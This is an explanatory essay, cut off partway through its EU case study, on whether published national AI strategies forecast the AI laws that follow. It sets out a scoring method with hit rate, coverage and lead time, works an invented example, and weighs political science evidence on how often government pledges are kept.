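# Do published government AI strategies predict the AI laws that follow?

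## National AI strategies, and how to score one as a forecast

A national AI strategy is a published government document that sets aims and priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) across a country or union of countries. A typical strategy covers research funding, skills, the use of AI in public services and the principles the government wants developers to follow. Some also contain plans for new laws. Canada's government published the first in 2017, and nearly half of the world's states now have one.

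National AI strategies may give advance notice of law, as many people assume, because governments have usually argued about their intentions before writing them down. But a strategy is easy to publish, and a cabinet can announce a bill one year and abandon it the next. Enough time has passed since 2017 to compare strategies with what legislatures later did. The European Union (EU), South Korea, Japan and a few other places have passed general AI laws, while many governments with strategies have passed none.

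### Strategies, white papers, plans, bills and rules

The number of national AI strategies depends on what qualifies as one. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 states and accepted any document that deals strictly with AI and covers an entire country. A document titled "action plan" or "policy framework" can therefore qualify, but a digital strategy with a chapter on AI does not, nor does a plan for a single sector or department, such as the Canadian government's AI strategy for its own civil service.

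A strategy binds nobody by itself. *Strategy Without Statute*, an African Law Matters commentary on the strategy that Zimbabwe's president launched in March 2026, explains that citizens cannot sue under the strategy, regulators cannot enforce it, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring it. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved the text, but the constitution gives the power to make law to Parliament and the president together. The strategy names a National Digital Regulatory Committee as the future AI regulator, but the committee has no legal powers until Parliament passes an Act to create it. A Zimbabwean refused a loan by an algorithm has to rely on a data protection act that came into force in 2022.

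A white paper is narrower than a strategy. A government uses it to set out proposals on one problem, usually to collect comments before anyone drafts a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper on AI in February 2020, and the EU's AI Act came into force about four and a half years later, on 1 August 2024.

A legislative plan is an official list of the laws that a government or parliament intends to draft or debate. China's legislature and cabinet each publish one every year. In Britain the nearest equivalent is the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for the coming session of Parliament. These lists cover only laws, and only for the next year or so.

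A bill is a draft law before a legislature, and most bills fail. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a country-by-country record updated monthly, reports more than 40 AI bills in Brazil's Congress. The best known would create a general AI law. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but it was still waiting in the lower house in the May 2026 edition of the record.

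A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that the state can enforce, and only a legislature passes statutes. The difference matters most for China, where government agencies jointly issued the rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) that took effect in August 2023. Companies must follow those rules, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union notes that they are not a formal legislative act.

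Soft law is any official measure that carries no legal penalty, such as guidelines, principles or voluntary codes. A statute can also contain soft law. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes Taiwan and Japan as avoiding penalties in favour of voluntary guidelines, although both have passed AI statutes. A rule in a statute was made by a legislature, but it may not be strict.

### From Canada in 2017 to 95 countries

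China and Finland followed Canada within the same year. By December 2020, more than 30 other countries and regions had published similar documents, according to the *2021 AI Index Report*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries by the same date. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Timing may explain some of the rest, since Faveri and Bhasin searched years later and could find documents that a 2020 count would have missed.

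They later counted 68 countries with a strategy at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, when another 30 governments were preparing one and five had called for one. The early adopters were mostly rich countries with strong research sectors, but more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The figure of 95 is accurate to within a few countries. Faveri and Bhasin's own appendix lists 93. It includes South Africa, whose government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 after reports that some of its academic references did not exist. It lists Vietnam as "in progress", although the government approved a strategy for AI research and use in 2021. Zimbabwe, also listed as "in progress", has since published its strategy. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but very few countries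 have a general AI statute, so moving one or two of them changes the percentages calculated later.

The content of national AI strategies matters more for forecasting than their number. Faveri and Bhasin coded the text of 74 strategies and found support for national AI research in 71, ethical use of AI in 68, and a focus on legislation and regulation in fewer than 30. Most strategies are not mainly about law, so they often contain little that would help predict new laws.

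### Turning a strategy into a scorecard

To score a strategy, a reader first has to separate its announced measures from its general aims. An announced measure is a law, a sum of money or an enforcement step that the government says will come, described specifically enough to check later. An example is "The transport ministry will submit a bill on driverless vehicles by the end of 2021." A statement such as "We will promote trustworthy AI" does not count because no event could show it to be false.

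In Zimbabwe's strategy, for example, the proposed regulator counts as an announced measure because we can check whether Parliament creates it. The strategy has no implementation budget, so there is no spending figure to check for its flagship projects. African Law Matters urges the government to bring a bill to Parliament within twelve months, but the strategy can't be scored on that deadline because a commentator set it.

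The scorer then needs to write down a date and a test for each announced measure before looking up what happened. The test specifies the kind of instrument (statute, regulation, budget line, fine), the body that has to act and what the instrument must contain. The date is the government's deadline if it gave one, and otherwise the end of the strategy's stated period, which is 2030 for Zimbabwe.

A scorer has to choose which date counts as the date of a law. South Korea's National Assembly adopted its AI law in December 2024. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* gives 21 January 2025 for its enactment and 22 January 2026 for the start of enforcement, so the choice can move the date by about thirteen months. The sensible choice is the day the legislature gives its final approval, since that is when the forecast comes true, and a scorer should use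 the same kind of date for every country.

When the date arrives, the measure gets one of four verdicts:

- Arrived as announced: the instrument came, from the right kind of body, with the main content the government had described. If it came late, the scorer notes the delay.
- Arrived in another form: the government pursued the same purpose by different means, for example with guidelines where it had announced a statute.
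- Still pending: the measure has not come, but there are official signs of work on it, such as a live bill or a consultation.
- Dropped: the government cancelled the measure, or let it lapse and put nothing in its place.

Working forwards from the strategy misses the laws that nobody announced, so the scorer also has to list the important AI measures the country adopted over the period and check whether an earlier strategy had announced each one. The scorer needs a rule for which measures are important, because raw counts mislead. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country, but warns that one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones. A workable rule is to include any measure that applies nationwide and either puts legal duties on AI developers or users, creates a public body, or commits a large sum.

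This gives three numbers, calculated from four counts. A is the number of measures that arrived as announced, F the number that arrived in another form, P the number still pending and D the number the government dropped.

Hit rate = (A + F) ÷ (A + F + P + D)

Coverage = important adopted measures that an earlier strategy announced ÷ all important adopted measures

Lead time = date of adoption − date of announcement

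Readers can use hit rate to judge how far to trust an announcement, and coverage to judge how much will come as a surprise. A government can do well on one and badly on the other. If it announces one modest law, passes it, and also passes many others without warning, its hit rate is 100 per cent but its coverage is low.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the imaginary country of Marovia publishes a strategy in January 2020, and a scorer finds six announced measures in it and checks them at the end of 2025.

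| Announced measure (invented) | Test | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing statute | Parliament passes it by end of 2021 | Passed in March 2021 | Arrived as announced |
| 200 million for AI research | Sum appears in a budget by end of 2022 | In the budget of July 2020 | Arrived as announced |
| New AI regulator | An act creates it by end of 2023 | In January 2023 an act gives the job to the data protection office | Arrived in another form |
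| Statute on driverless vehicles | Parliament passes it by end of 2026 | Bill in committee | Still pending |
| Binding rules on police face recognition | Ministry issues them by end of 2022 | Minister cancels the plan | Dropped |
| Statute on high-risk AI | Parliament passes it by end of 2023 | Bill lapses at an election, with no successor | Dropped |

The hit rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent. A stricter count that accepts only measures that arrived as announced gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent. Leaving out the pending bill gives 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. All three figures are defensible, and they differ enough that it is worth printing the verdicts alongside any percentage.

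Suppose that Marovia adopted seven important AI measures in those six years. Three are the ones in the table. The other four are a criminal offence of making sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), an order restricting chip exports, labelling rules for AI-generated content and limits on chatbots for children. Coverage is 3 ÷ 7, or 43 per cent. The lead times are 6, 14 and 36 months, with a median of 14. This median slightly understates the typical lead time, because pending measures have no lead time yet and slow measures are the most likely to be pending.

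Somebody who planned around Marovia's strategy would have prepared for two laws that never came and been unprepared for four measures that did. Whether 50 per cent is a good hit rate depends on what a person could have guessed without reading the strategy. Almost every strategy includes support for research, so a forecaster who knew nothing about Marovia could have predicted that its government would spend something on AI. Predicting the bill on high-risk AI was much riskier, and that prediction failed. A fair score therefore compares each forecast with the base rate, meaning how often governments adopt such measures in general.

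### Why a strategy before every law proves little

A common argument for reading strategies closely leaves out that comparison. Jones (2023), in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals updated in October 2026, observes that the governance of AI "often, if not always" begins with a national strategy or ethics policy. This is roughly right as a description of the order in which governments act. But coming first doesn't make a strategy a sign of a coming law, since every country that has passed an AI law also had a finance ministry beforehand, and nobody treats a new finance ministry as a sign of coming AI legislation.

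The observation concerns the chance that a country with an AI law also has a strategy, but a forecaster wants the chance that a country with a strategy will pass a law. When most countries have strategies and few have laws, the first chance can be high while the second is low.

Seven jurisdictions outside the EU have a general AI statute, meaning one that covers AI as a whole. The Inter-Parliamentary Union records six: Peru (2023), South Korea (2024), and El Salvador, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam (all 2025). PPC Land adds Taiwan. The seven laws differ greatly in strictness, and El Salvador's largely promotes the industry. The count excludes Russia. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the law in July 2026, but it covers only large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

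The number of countries with an AI law depends on how the EU is counted, because the AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, from a consumer technology website, treats each member as a country with a law. In March 2026 it listed 33 countries, including the 27 EU members and China, which has no general AI statute. Counting each EU member separately and adding the seven other countries with AI laws gives 34. Counting the EU once gives eight, which is the better measure of how often governments decide to legislate, since a single act accounts for all 27 members. Italy passed its own national AI law in September 2025, but this changes neither total because Italy is already counted as part of the EU.

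The table compares these laws with Faveri and Bhasin's list of strategies. All 27 EU members are on that list, as are Japan, Peru, South Korea and Taiwan. Vietnam and Kazakhstan are "in progress", and El Salvador has no strategy. The last row counts Vietnam and Kazakhstan as having strategies.

| Way of counting | With a strategy | With a general AI statute | With both | Share of those with a statute that have a strategy | Share of those with a strategy that have a statute |
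|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each EU member separately | 95 | 34 | 31 | 91% | 33% |
| EU as one | 69 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 7% |
| EU as one, Vietnam and Kazakhstan moved | 71 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 10% |

Only a third of the countries with an AI strategy are under a general AI law, and nearly all of those are in the EU. If the EU is counted as a single legislator, between 7 and 10 per cent of strategies have a general AI statute to go with them. The familiar claim looks sound on the first row because that row shows the reverse share, the 91 per cent of countries under a general AI law that have a strategy.

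Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows why:

P(law given strategy) = P(strategy given law) × P(law) ÷ P(strategy)

Counting the EU as one unit reduces the 205 states to 179 units. On the middle row, the formula gives 0.625 × (8 ÷ 179) ÷ (69 ÷ 179), which is 0.07. Because so few units have laws, the result would be low even if every unit with a law also had a strategy. If every government published a strategy, P(strategy) and P(strategy given law) would both equal 1, and the formula would give P(law), the base rate. Knowing that a country had a strategy would then not help a forecaster predict whether it would pass a law.

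All 19 countries in the G20 are already on Faveri and Bhasin's list of countries with AI strategies. Between 2016 and 2025, five of them passed no AI-related laws, China passed one and the United States passed 25, according to Stanford HAI's data, which cover any AI-related law, not only general ones. Since all 19 have a strategy, having one does not distinguish the countries that passed many AI-related laws from those that passed few or none.

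Worldwide, though, strategies and laws do go together to some extent. On the middle row, 5 of the 69 units with a strategy (7 per cent) have a general statute, against 3 of the 110 without a strategy (just under 3 per cent). The difference is real but based on very small numbers, and part of the difference must arise because states with large civil services produce more of both. Many strategies are also recent, and laws take time to pass. Comparitech found 47 countries working on AI legislation. If many of them pass laws, the figures in the right-hand column will rise.

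The table, however, records only whether a country has both documents, not which came first, so it may overstate how well strategies predict laws. Japan's AI statute, for instance, requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan, so this plan could not have predicted the statute.

The existence of a strategy predicts little about the laws that follow, but a specific statement inside it might predict a good deal. The scoring therefore applies to individual announced measures, not whole documents.

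### Vague wording, hindsight and plans that cause their own results

One difficulty in scoring single statements is that many are vague. Governments often promise, for example, to "develop an appropriate regulatory framework", which could mean a statute or a voluntary code. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook groups legislation with standards, certification and "other softer approaches" under the single heading "Adopt a Regulatory Framework". If the scorer accepts any of these, the government can hardly fail. It is better to leave such statements out of the hit rate and report how many there were, because a strategy with two checkable promises and forty vague ones is a weak forecast even if both checkable promises come true.

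Borrowed wording makes a national AI strategy less reliable as a forecast of the laws that follow. Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies in Africa closely follow the African Union's continental strategy, and they suggest that governments with little AI expertise use it as a template. A sentence that a ministry took from a template is weaker evidence of what its cabinet intends than one the cabinet fought over. Readers can rarely tell the two apart from the text alone.

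Hindsight is harder to guard against, because the scorer already knows which laws passed. A scorer who knows that a country later banned emotion recognition at work will read an old sentence about the dignity of workers as a sign of the ban, but will dismiss the same sentence as rhetoric if no ban followed. Extracting the measures before looking up any laws helps, and so does having a second reader work separately. Neither fully solves the problem, since few people likely to do this work will be unaware of the EU's AI Act. Faveri and Bhasin copied the supporting passage next to every code they assigned, which at least lets others dispute a reading.

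The choice of document can also introduce hindsight bias. Governments revise their strategies, and a revision published a few months before a law may describe a bill that officials have already drafted. Scoring that version produces a high hit rate but a useless lead time, so lead time should run from the earliest version that contains the measure. Strategies should be selected by publication date, not by whether anything came of them, and the sample should include those that governments later withdrew. Even then, the sample will have gaps. Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain the text of ten countries' strategies.

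The last difficulty is that a strategy is a statement of intent. A government that announces a law can also instruct a ministry to draft it, set a deadline and fund it. Stanford HAI warns that its map of strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress". A high hit rate may therefore reflect a government keeping its word, not its ability to foresee events. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to know which rules to prepare for, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that publishing strategies leads countries to legislate.

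Foreign laws can also influence a country's legislation, as the Inter-Parliamentary Union notes the EU's AI Act has done in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. If one of those countries passes a law that matches its own strategy, the EU's example may have shaped both. Publishing a strategy can also work against a measure by giving its opponents time to organise. One rough check is to look at similar countries that never announced the measure. If they adopt it at about the same rate, the announcement probably did little to bring it about, and a reader could have forecast it just as well from what those countries were doing.

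## Three views of what a strategy says about later laws

Most people who score a national AI strategy already expect one of three results. Some see a strategy as the first stage of lawmaking and expect most of its announced measures to follow. Others think governments write strategies to impress investors, rival countries and voters, and expect later laws to have little to do with the strategies. A third group believes that elections, scandals and new technology decide which laws pass, whatever a ministry published a few years earlier. Few scholars hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best evidence against each view comes from the same researchers who supply the evidence for it.

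### Strategies as the opening stage of lawmaking

Jones argues that governments usually publish a strategy or an ethics policy before they pass a law because AI could change a great deal, and they have to balance encouraging innovation with regulating risks. On this account, a government works out that balance in the strategy and later puts it into force through a statute. The order alone is weak evidence for the opening-stage view, because far more countries have strategies than AI statutes. But a supporter of the view can accept this and still argue that a specific promise deserves trust, provided that governments usually try to do what they announce and usually succeed.

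In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more respondents disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Political scientists who have checked such promises one by one are more positive. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) collected 18,743 pledges that parties made before the formation of 54 governments in Canada, the United States, Bulgaria and nine western European countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if a researcher could later gather evidence on whether it had been fulfilled, which includes a promise to cut a particular tax but excludes "we support fair treatment for all". The test is almost the same as the one for an announced measure in an AI strategy, except that Thomson and colleagues also accepted softer wording such as "we favor" when the party's support was unequivocal.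 They then checked legislation, ministerial decrees, budgets and other records, and in most countries sorted the pledges into fully kept, partly kept and not kept.

It was harder to agree on what counts as a pledge than on whether a government had kept one. Nine researchers separately coded part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and found 99 pledges between them, but the average pair agreed on 74 per cent. When seven researchers judged the outcomes of 40 randomly chosen pledges, pairs agreed 93 per cent of the time. The second figure is slightly inflated because a specialist on each country had already picked out the evidence that the others judged. People who score AI strategies will probably disagree mostly about which sentences are promises.

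Parties that went on to govern kept, at least partly, 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent. The figure was 86 per cent in Britain, where every government in the sample was a single-party majority. Parties kept a smaller share of their pledges when they shared power. In Sweden, single-party minority governments kept 87 per cent and a majority coalition kept 68 per cent.

Across all the countries, the odds of keeping a pledge were about a third as high for a majority coalition as for a single-party majority government. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a pledge with an 86 per cent chance under single-party rule would have about a 68 per cent chance under a majority coalition. Lacking a parliamentary majority made less difference than one might expect. A Canadian minority government that lasted just over a year at least partly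 kept 72 per cent of its pledges.

Within coalitions, the odds of a pledge being fulfilled were 85 per cent higher if it came from the prime minister's party, while control of the relevant ministry made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI strategies, whether the prime minister's party backs a promised law matters more than which party runs the digital ministry.

In the journal version of the study, Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) extend the data to more than 20,000 pledges in 57 campaigns and reach the same general conclusion. Naurin, Royed and Thomson also reach it in their book-length comparison, *Party Mandates and Democracy*, reporting that governments in most countries act on a majority of pledges most of the time.

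Annual government speeches, such as the British King's Speech and the American State of the Union address, are closer to national AI strategies than manifestos are, because they come from a government already in office rather than a party that may lose the election. Bevan, John and Jennings (2011), in *Keeping party programmes on track*, sorted the British speeches from 1911 to 2008, and the Acts of Parliament from the same years, into one set of policy topics. They found that topics in the speeches carried over into the Acts, but the link grew stronger over time under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and other governments.

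Breunig, Grossman and Schnatterer (2019), in *Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy*, looked for the same link between 1983 and 2004 in eight democracies, whose legislatures passed nearly 18,000 laws in that time. They measured how much of each government speech dealt with each of seven broad topics, such as welfare or foreign policy, and counted the laws on each topic every quarter. More attention to a topic went with more laws on it, and they conclude that speeches are a useful precursor of legislation. For Germany, their model predicts about seven economic laws if the speech doesn't mention the economy and just over nine if it is entirely about the economy.

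The best reply to the opening-stage view starts with how few laws a speech adds. Seven laws pass on a topic without any announcement, and devoting a whole speech to it adds about two. A more ordinary change of emphasis, an extra 12 per cent of the speech, goes with only about 4 per cent more laws. Even that estimate is uncertain, because a link of this size would appear by chance more than one time in twenty if speeches had no effect. Another calculation in the same chapter has the number of laws rising from eight to nearly thirteen, which is hard to reconcile with the model's coefficient. Breunig and colleagues also count every law on a topic, without checking whether the laws that passed were the ones in the speech.

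The pledge figures also look less impressive when compared with what would have happened anyway. Of the 8,547 pledges, 755 were promises to leave something as it was, and governments kept 89 per cent of those. Without them, the overall rate falls from 59 to 56 per cent. In Germany, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges came at least partly true. Thomson and colleagues explain such results partly by overlap, since rival parties often promise similar things, and partly by uncontentious measures that any government would pass. A governing party's rate should therefore be compared with a rate like the German opposition's, not with zero.

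It is also unclear how far findings about manifestos apply to AI strategies. The 12 countries studied are all in Europe and North America, so the data don't directly cover China, Japan or South Korea. A party can lose votes for breaking a prominent pledge, but few voters are likely to know what their country's AI strategy contains. A strategy can also outlast a parliament, while a throne speech covers about a year and the government can adjust its plans in the next one. If the political science findings do carry over, they should apply better to legislative plans, which resemble throne speeches, than to national AI strategies.

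### Strategies as statements of ambition

Another view is that a government may write a strategy mainly to impress investors, foreign governments and voters, since a strategy is easy to publish and they may all notice it. If so, the sentences about law may be there to make the government look responsible or modern, and a reader who takes them as a schedule for parliament has misunderstood the document.

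Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, make the most detailed case for a similar view. They read 14 documents setting out the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, including a speech by President Macron and a summary of a White House summit, and they call such texts a hybrid of policy and discourse. All four governments told nearly the same story, in which AI is inevitable, a country that falls behind in the international competition will suffer, the outcome is not fully certain, and national leaders must therefore take charge.

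The documents differed mainly in the kind of country that AI was supposed to help build. The German government promised ethical AI for a manufacturing economy, under the label "AI made in Germany". Macron drew on Descartes to present AI as a means of human progress. The Trump administration said AI would empower American workers and would develop best in free markets. The Chinese plan of 2017 described systems that would track changes in the public's psychology and help keep society stable. These passages show more about how each government wanted people to see its country than about which bills it would introduce.

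Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, add evidence from the people who write these texts. One of the three spent six months taking part in three committees drafting strategies. The team also interviewed three policy experts who had helped to write or publicise several strategies, and analysed 22 strategies that European governments published between September 2017 and February 2020. The drafters said they wrote for companies, civil society and the general public as well as for officials. One adviser described setting "very generic goals" and broad directions. Another recalled that the president imposed the rhetoric in one country, while in others the theme was the fear of missing an industrial revolution or the wish to become the region's hub for innovation. Drafters also wanted to calm what one called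 the media's "hysteria" about AI.

Bucher and colleagues find the same purpose in the texts. The Czech strategy includes a reminder that a Czech writer, Karel Čapek, coined the word "robot" in 1920. The Finnish government wants Finland to be among the frontrunners in applying AI, and the Belgian strategy combines talk of exciting times with a warning about falling behind. Bucher and colleagues argue that governments pair fear and hope in this way to create urgency. They also mention the common talk of a "global AI race" and cite a 2021 article by Radu on the great-power rivalry that feeds it. Such talk gives a government a reason to promise investment and, if anything, to avoid promising restrictions on its own companies.

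Some governments also had a motive for publishing that had nothing to do with planning laws. In December 2018 the European Commission's coordinated plan on AI required every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. Many missed the deadline, and those that met it may have published because of it, without having decided much about legislation.

LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes a text analysis of government AI strategies that used x.Machina, an open-access platform for mapping AI governance co-founded by Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers. The analysis found that governments combine aims such as economic growth and public service reform in more varied ways than the common division into American, European and Chinese models of AI policy suggests. If strategies fell into those three groups, a forecaster could take a strategy's group as a hint about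 the kind of law to come. As it is, a reader can probably learn more from a strategy's mix of aims about what the government hopes to gain from AI than about whether it will copy the EU's AI Act.

Ethical language is an especially doubtful guide to later laws. Faveri and Bhasin found support for the ethical use of AI in nearly every strategy they coded, but much less agreement on human rights goals or on giving the public a part in decisions. They warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the vocabulary of ethics without acting on it. Thomson and colleagues describe similar behaviour in election campaigns, where parties have good reasons to make pledges they may not be able to keep. American Republicans, for instance, regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion. It would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress, but such a pledge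 shows commitment to key supporters whether or not it succeeds.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that announcements take little effort. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared the public's main concerns in Britain and the United States between 1951 and 2003 with the content of government speeches, laws and budgets. Speeches, which face the least institutional friction, followed the public's concerns most closely, and the response weakened as friction increased. A head of government can mention a new concern in a speech within weeks, while a law on it needs drafting, votes and time in the legislature.

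A government can write a strategy to impress people and still mean what it promises. Election manifestos are written to win votes, yet governing parties carry out more than half of the testable pledges in them. We therefore can't judge how accurate an AI strategy is from its intended audience alone.

The text studies can't settle the question either, because they don't compare promises with results. Bareis and Katzenbach say they do not focus mainly on announcements of policy, funding or regulation. Bucher and colleagues did not try to trace how strategies affect anyone's behaviour. A single sentence committing a minister to introduce a bill by a certain date would hardly affect an analysis of the mix of priorities in a long strategy, but it might be the only sentence a forecaster needs.

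Some of the same researchers also describe how ambition turns into action. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments back their visions with large sums of money, and that the resulting projects, infrastructure and organisations make it harder to change course. Leaders who have made bold promises are also under pressure to deliver, because their reputations are at stake. Bucher and colleagues conclude that strategies help to authorise later investment and regulation. One adviser they interviewed described the aim as "something like a political mandate for action". If these researchers are right, even a vague strategy can lead to laws, but readers can't tell from its text which ones.

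Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, claim a stronger effect. They argue that the United States, China and the EU tell different stories about AI, and that these stories lead them to adopt conflicting policies that hinder international cooperation. If so, rhetoric would be a useful predictor in its own right. But with only three cases, which differ in almost every other respect, it is hard to know whether the stories shaped the policies or the same economic and political interests shaped both.

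### Laws made by events and elections

Someone who thinks events make the laws can accept that governments mean what they publish. But a legislature has time for only so many laws, so a government has to choose among its plans every year. It chooses according to what is urgent at the time, which the officials who drafted the strategy could not have known. A different government may also be in power by then. On this view, a law that matches an old strategy shows mainly that the subject was still pressing and that the people in charge had not changed their minds.

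Breunig and colleagues' data support this argument more strongly than they support the link between speeches and laws. In the three months before an election, legislatures passed about 70 per cent more laws on a topic than at other times. A speech wholly about one topic was associated with about 35 per cent more laws on that topic. The model predicts about 15 laws on a topic in the worst economic conditions and about eight in the best. The differences between countries are larger still. The United States passed nearly seven times as many laws per topic as Canada. A reader who knew the country, the state of the economy and the election date would therefore have predicted the volume of legislation better than one who knew only the speech.

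Froio, Bevan and Jennings (2016), in *Party Mandates and the Politics of Attention*, find that Britain's legislative programme responds to the governing party's platform and also to such outside pressures as the opposition's platform, the priorities of the public and the mass media. Bevan, John and Jennings give similar reasons for the imperfect match between throne speeches and Acts, and add unexpected events, rebellions by the government's own MPs and the practical difficulty of running a programme.

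AI policy is more exposed to surprises than policy in most fields. The 22 strategies that Bucher and colleagues analysed were all published by February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their drafters had little reason to plan rules for general-purpose chatbots. Chinese agencies had binding rules on generative AI in force within nine months of the release. The strongest evidence for the events view is the AI laws and orders that no strategy had announced.

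Elections can cancel plans more directly. Bareis and Katzenbach observe that governments revise and sometimes discard their AI strategies, and that a change of government has large effects on technology policy, citing the United States after the 2016 election. Governments that stay in office also rewrite their plans. Faveri and Bhasin report that by 2025 most major economies had updated their first strategies or were doing so, and that the newer versions give more weight to computing power, national control of data, safety and skilled workers. A government can drop an announced measure in such a rewrite without publicly cancelling it.

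Elections may change less than this suggests, though. Breunig and colleagues cite research in which the responsibilities of office shaped the issues a government dealt with much more than the parties in power did. A new minister inherits the same problems and mostly the same civil servants. The German opposition pledges that were fulfilled show that a proposal can survive its party's election defeat. Bevan and Greene (2016) also argue in *Setting the policy agenda* that parties pull policy towards their stated goals even when they can't complete their programmes.

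An event usually doesn't determine what a law contains. A chatbot scandal creates demand for some kind of law, and ministers who need one quickly are likely to use a proposal that officials have already worked out. If so, a strategy may predict the eventual law's content fairly well but its date poorly. Breunig and colleagues measured how many laws passed in good times and bad, which doesn't show whether the ideas in them were new.

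The events view also has a weakness as a forecasting method. One can always find an event shortly before a law, just as one can find a strategy before it. Scandals and technical breakthroughs happen every year, and most lead to no statute. Unless forecasters say in advance which events will lead to which laws, their forecasts are no better than the base rate.

### Four questions that separate the views

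These views lead to different expectations about the scorecards.

| Question | If strategies open the lawmaking process | If strategies state ambitions | If events and elections make the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the announced laws arrive? | Most did, roughly on time | Few did, and guidelines often replaced them | Some did, on dates the government had not planned |
| Had a strategy announced the laws that passed? | Usually | Only in very general terms | Often not, especially after the release of ChatGPT |
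| Do plans survive a change of government? | Usually, because officials carry on the work | The broad ambitions do, because all parties share them | Often not |
| Do strategies foretell money better than law? | Not by much | Yes, because investors and researchers want to hear about money | Yes, because a government can spend quickly |

Research on election pledges gives a rough benchmark for how often announced laws arrive. Governments fulfil about 56 per cent of their pledges to change something, so a hit rate near that figure would mean they keep AI promises roughly as often as election promises. A somewhat lower rate would not be very surprising, because a government can fulfil many pledges by decree or through the budget, while a statute needs a vote. A wide gap between the strict hit rate, which counts only measures that arrived as announced, and the looser one would favour the ambition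 view, because a government that cares mostly about its reputation loses little by replacing a promised statute with guidelines.

The share of adopted laws that a strategy had announced is separate from the share of promised bills that pass. If most promised bills pass but most adopted AI laws were not announced in a strategy, the opening-stage view and the events view are both partly right. To tell which view better fits the unannounced laws, a scorer has to look at their content. If a law's main ideas had already appeared in an earlier strategy as vague aims, an event probably only sped up the law. If nobody in the government had mentioned its subject, the strategy deserves no credit for it.

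To test whether plans survive elections, a scorer needs countries where power changed hands between the announcement and the deadline. New ministers often rename the plans they inherit, so the scorer should check whether the substance of the measure continued, whatever its title. China is a useful comparison because its government doesn't have to win competitive elections. If statutes announced there also fail to pass, elections can't be the whole explanation for why announced laws don't pass elsewhere.

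*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compares the aims of national strategies with the policy tools listed in the same strategies. In the most coherent strategies, goals about economic competitiveness came with well-developed funding programmes. A common weakness was that goals about ethics lacked matching regulation. These findings fit the idea that governments plan their spending in more detail than their laws, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes its sample only as "15-20" strategies and does not check whether governments later spent the money.

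Even if promised research funding does arrive more often, a strategy may not help much in predicting it, since nearly every government promises to support AI research. Promises to pass a statute by a set date are rarer and riskier, so when a government keeps one, that is better evidence that the strategy contained real information about its plans.

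## Strategies followed by laws: the European Union, South Korea and Japan

If strategies are the first stage of lawmaking, the evidence should be clearest in the European Union, South Korea and Japan. All three had an AI strategy by the end of 2019 and now have a general AI statute, which fits the order Jones describes. But to establish when a reader could have known that a statute was coming, we have to look at what each government wrote about law, and when.

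### The EU's path from strategy to AI Act

The EU's strategy is *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper that the European Commission sent to the other EU institutions in April 2018. Most of it concerns research, investment and skills. On law, the Commission promised only to monitor the technology and, if necessary, to "review existing legal frameworks". It set dates only for smaller tasks: draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and, by mid-2019, guidance on the Product Liability Directive (the EU law on compensation for defective products) and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules. The report came out in February 2020, about eight months late, and the guidance seems never to have appeared.

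None of this announces an AI statute. The Commission did urge the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to pass three bills already before them. Within a year they passed the bills on the free flow of non-personal data and on cybersecurity. They never passed the third, on privacy in electronic communications, and the Commission abandoned it in February 2025.

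In December 2018, the European Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which it had worked out with the member states. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an initiative to promote AI development, investment and cooperation. At the time, the Commission was still assessing whether the safety and liability rules were "fit for purpose". In the annex, it encouraged member states to set up regulatory sandboxes by the end of 2020. A sandbox lets a company try out a new product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The AI Act later required every member state to have one.

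So at the end of 2018, a careful reader would have expected amendments to product safety and liability law. The first public hint of broader legislation came in May 2019. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces it to "a cryptic few sentences" in the outgoing Commission's paper for a meeting of EU leaders in Sibiu, Romania.

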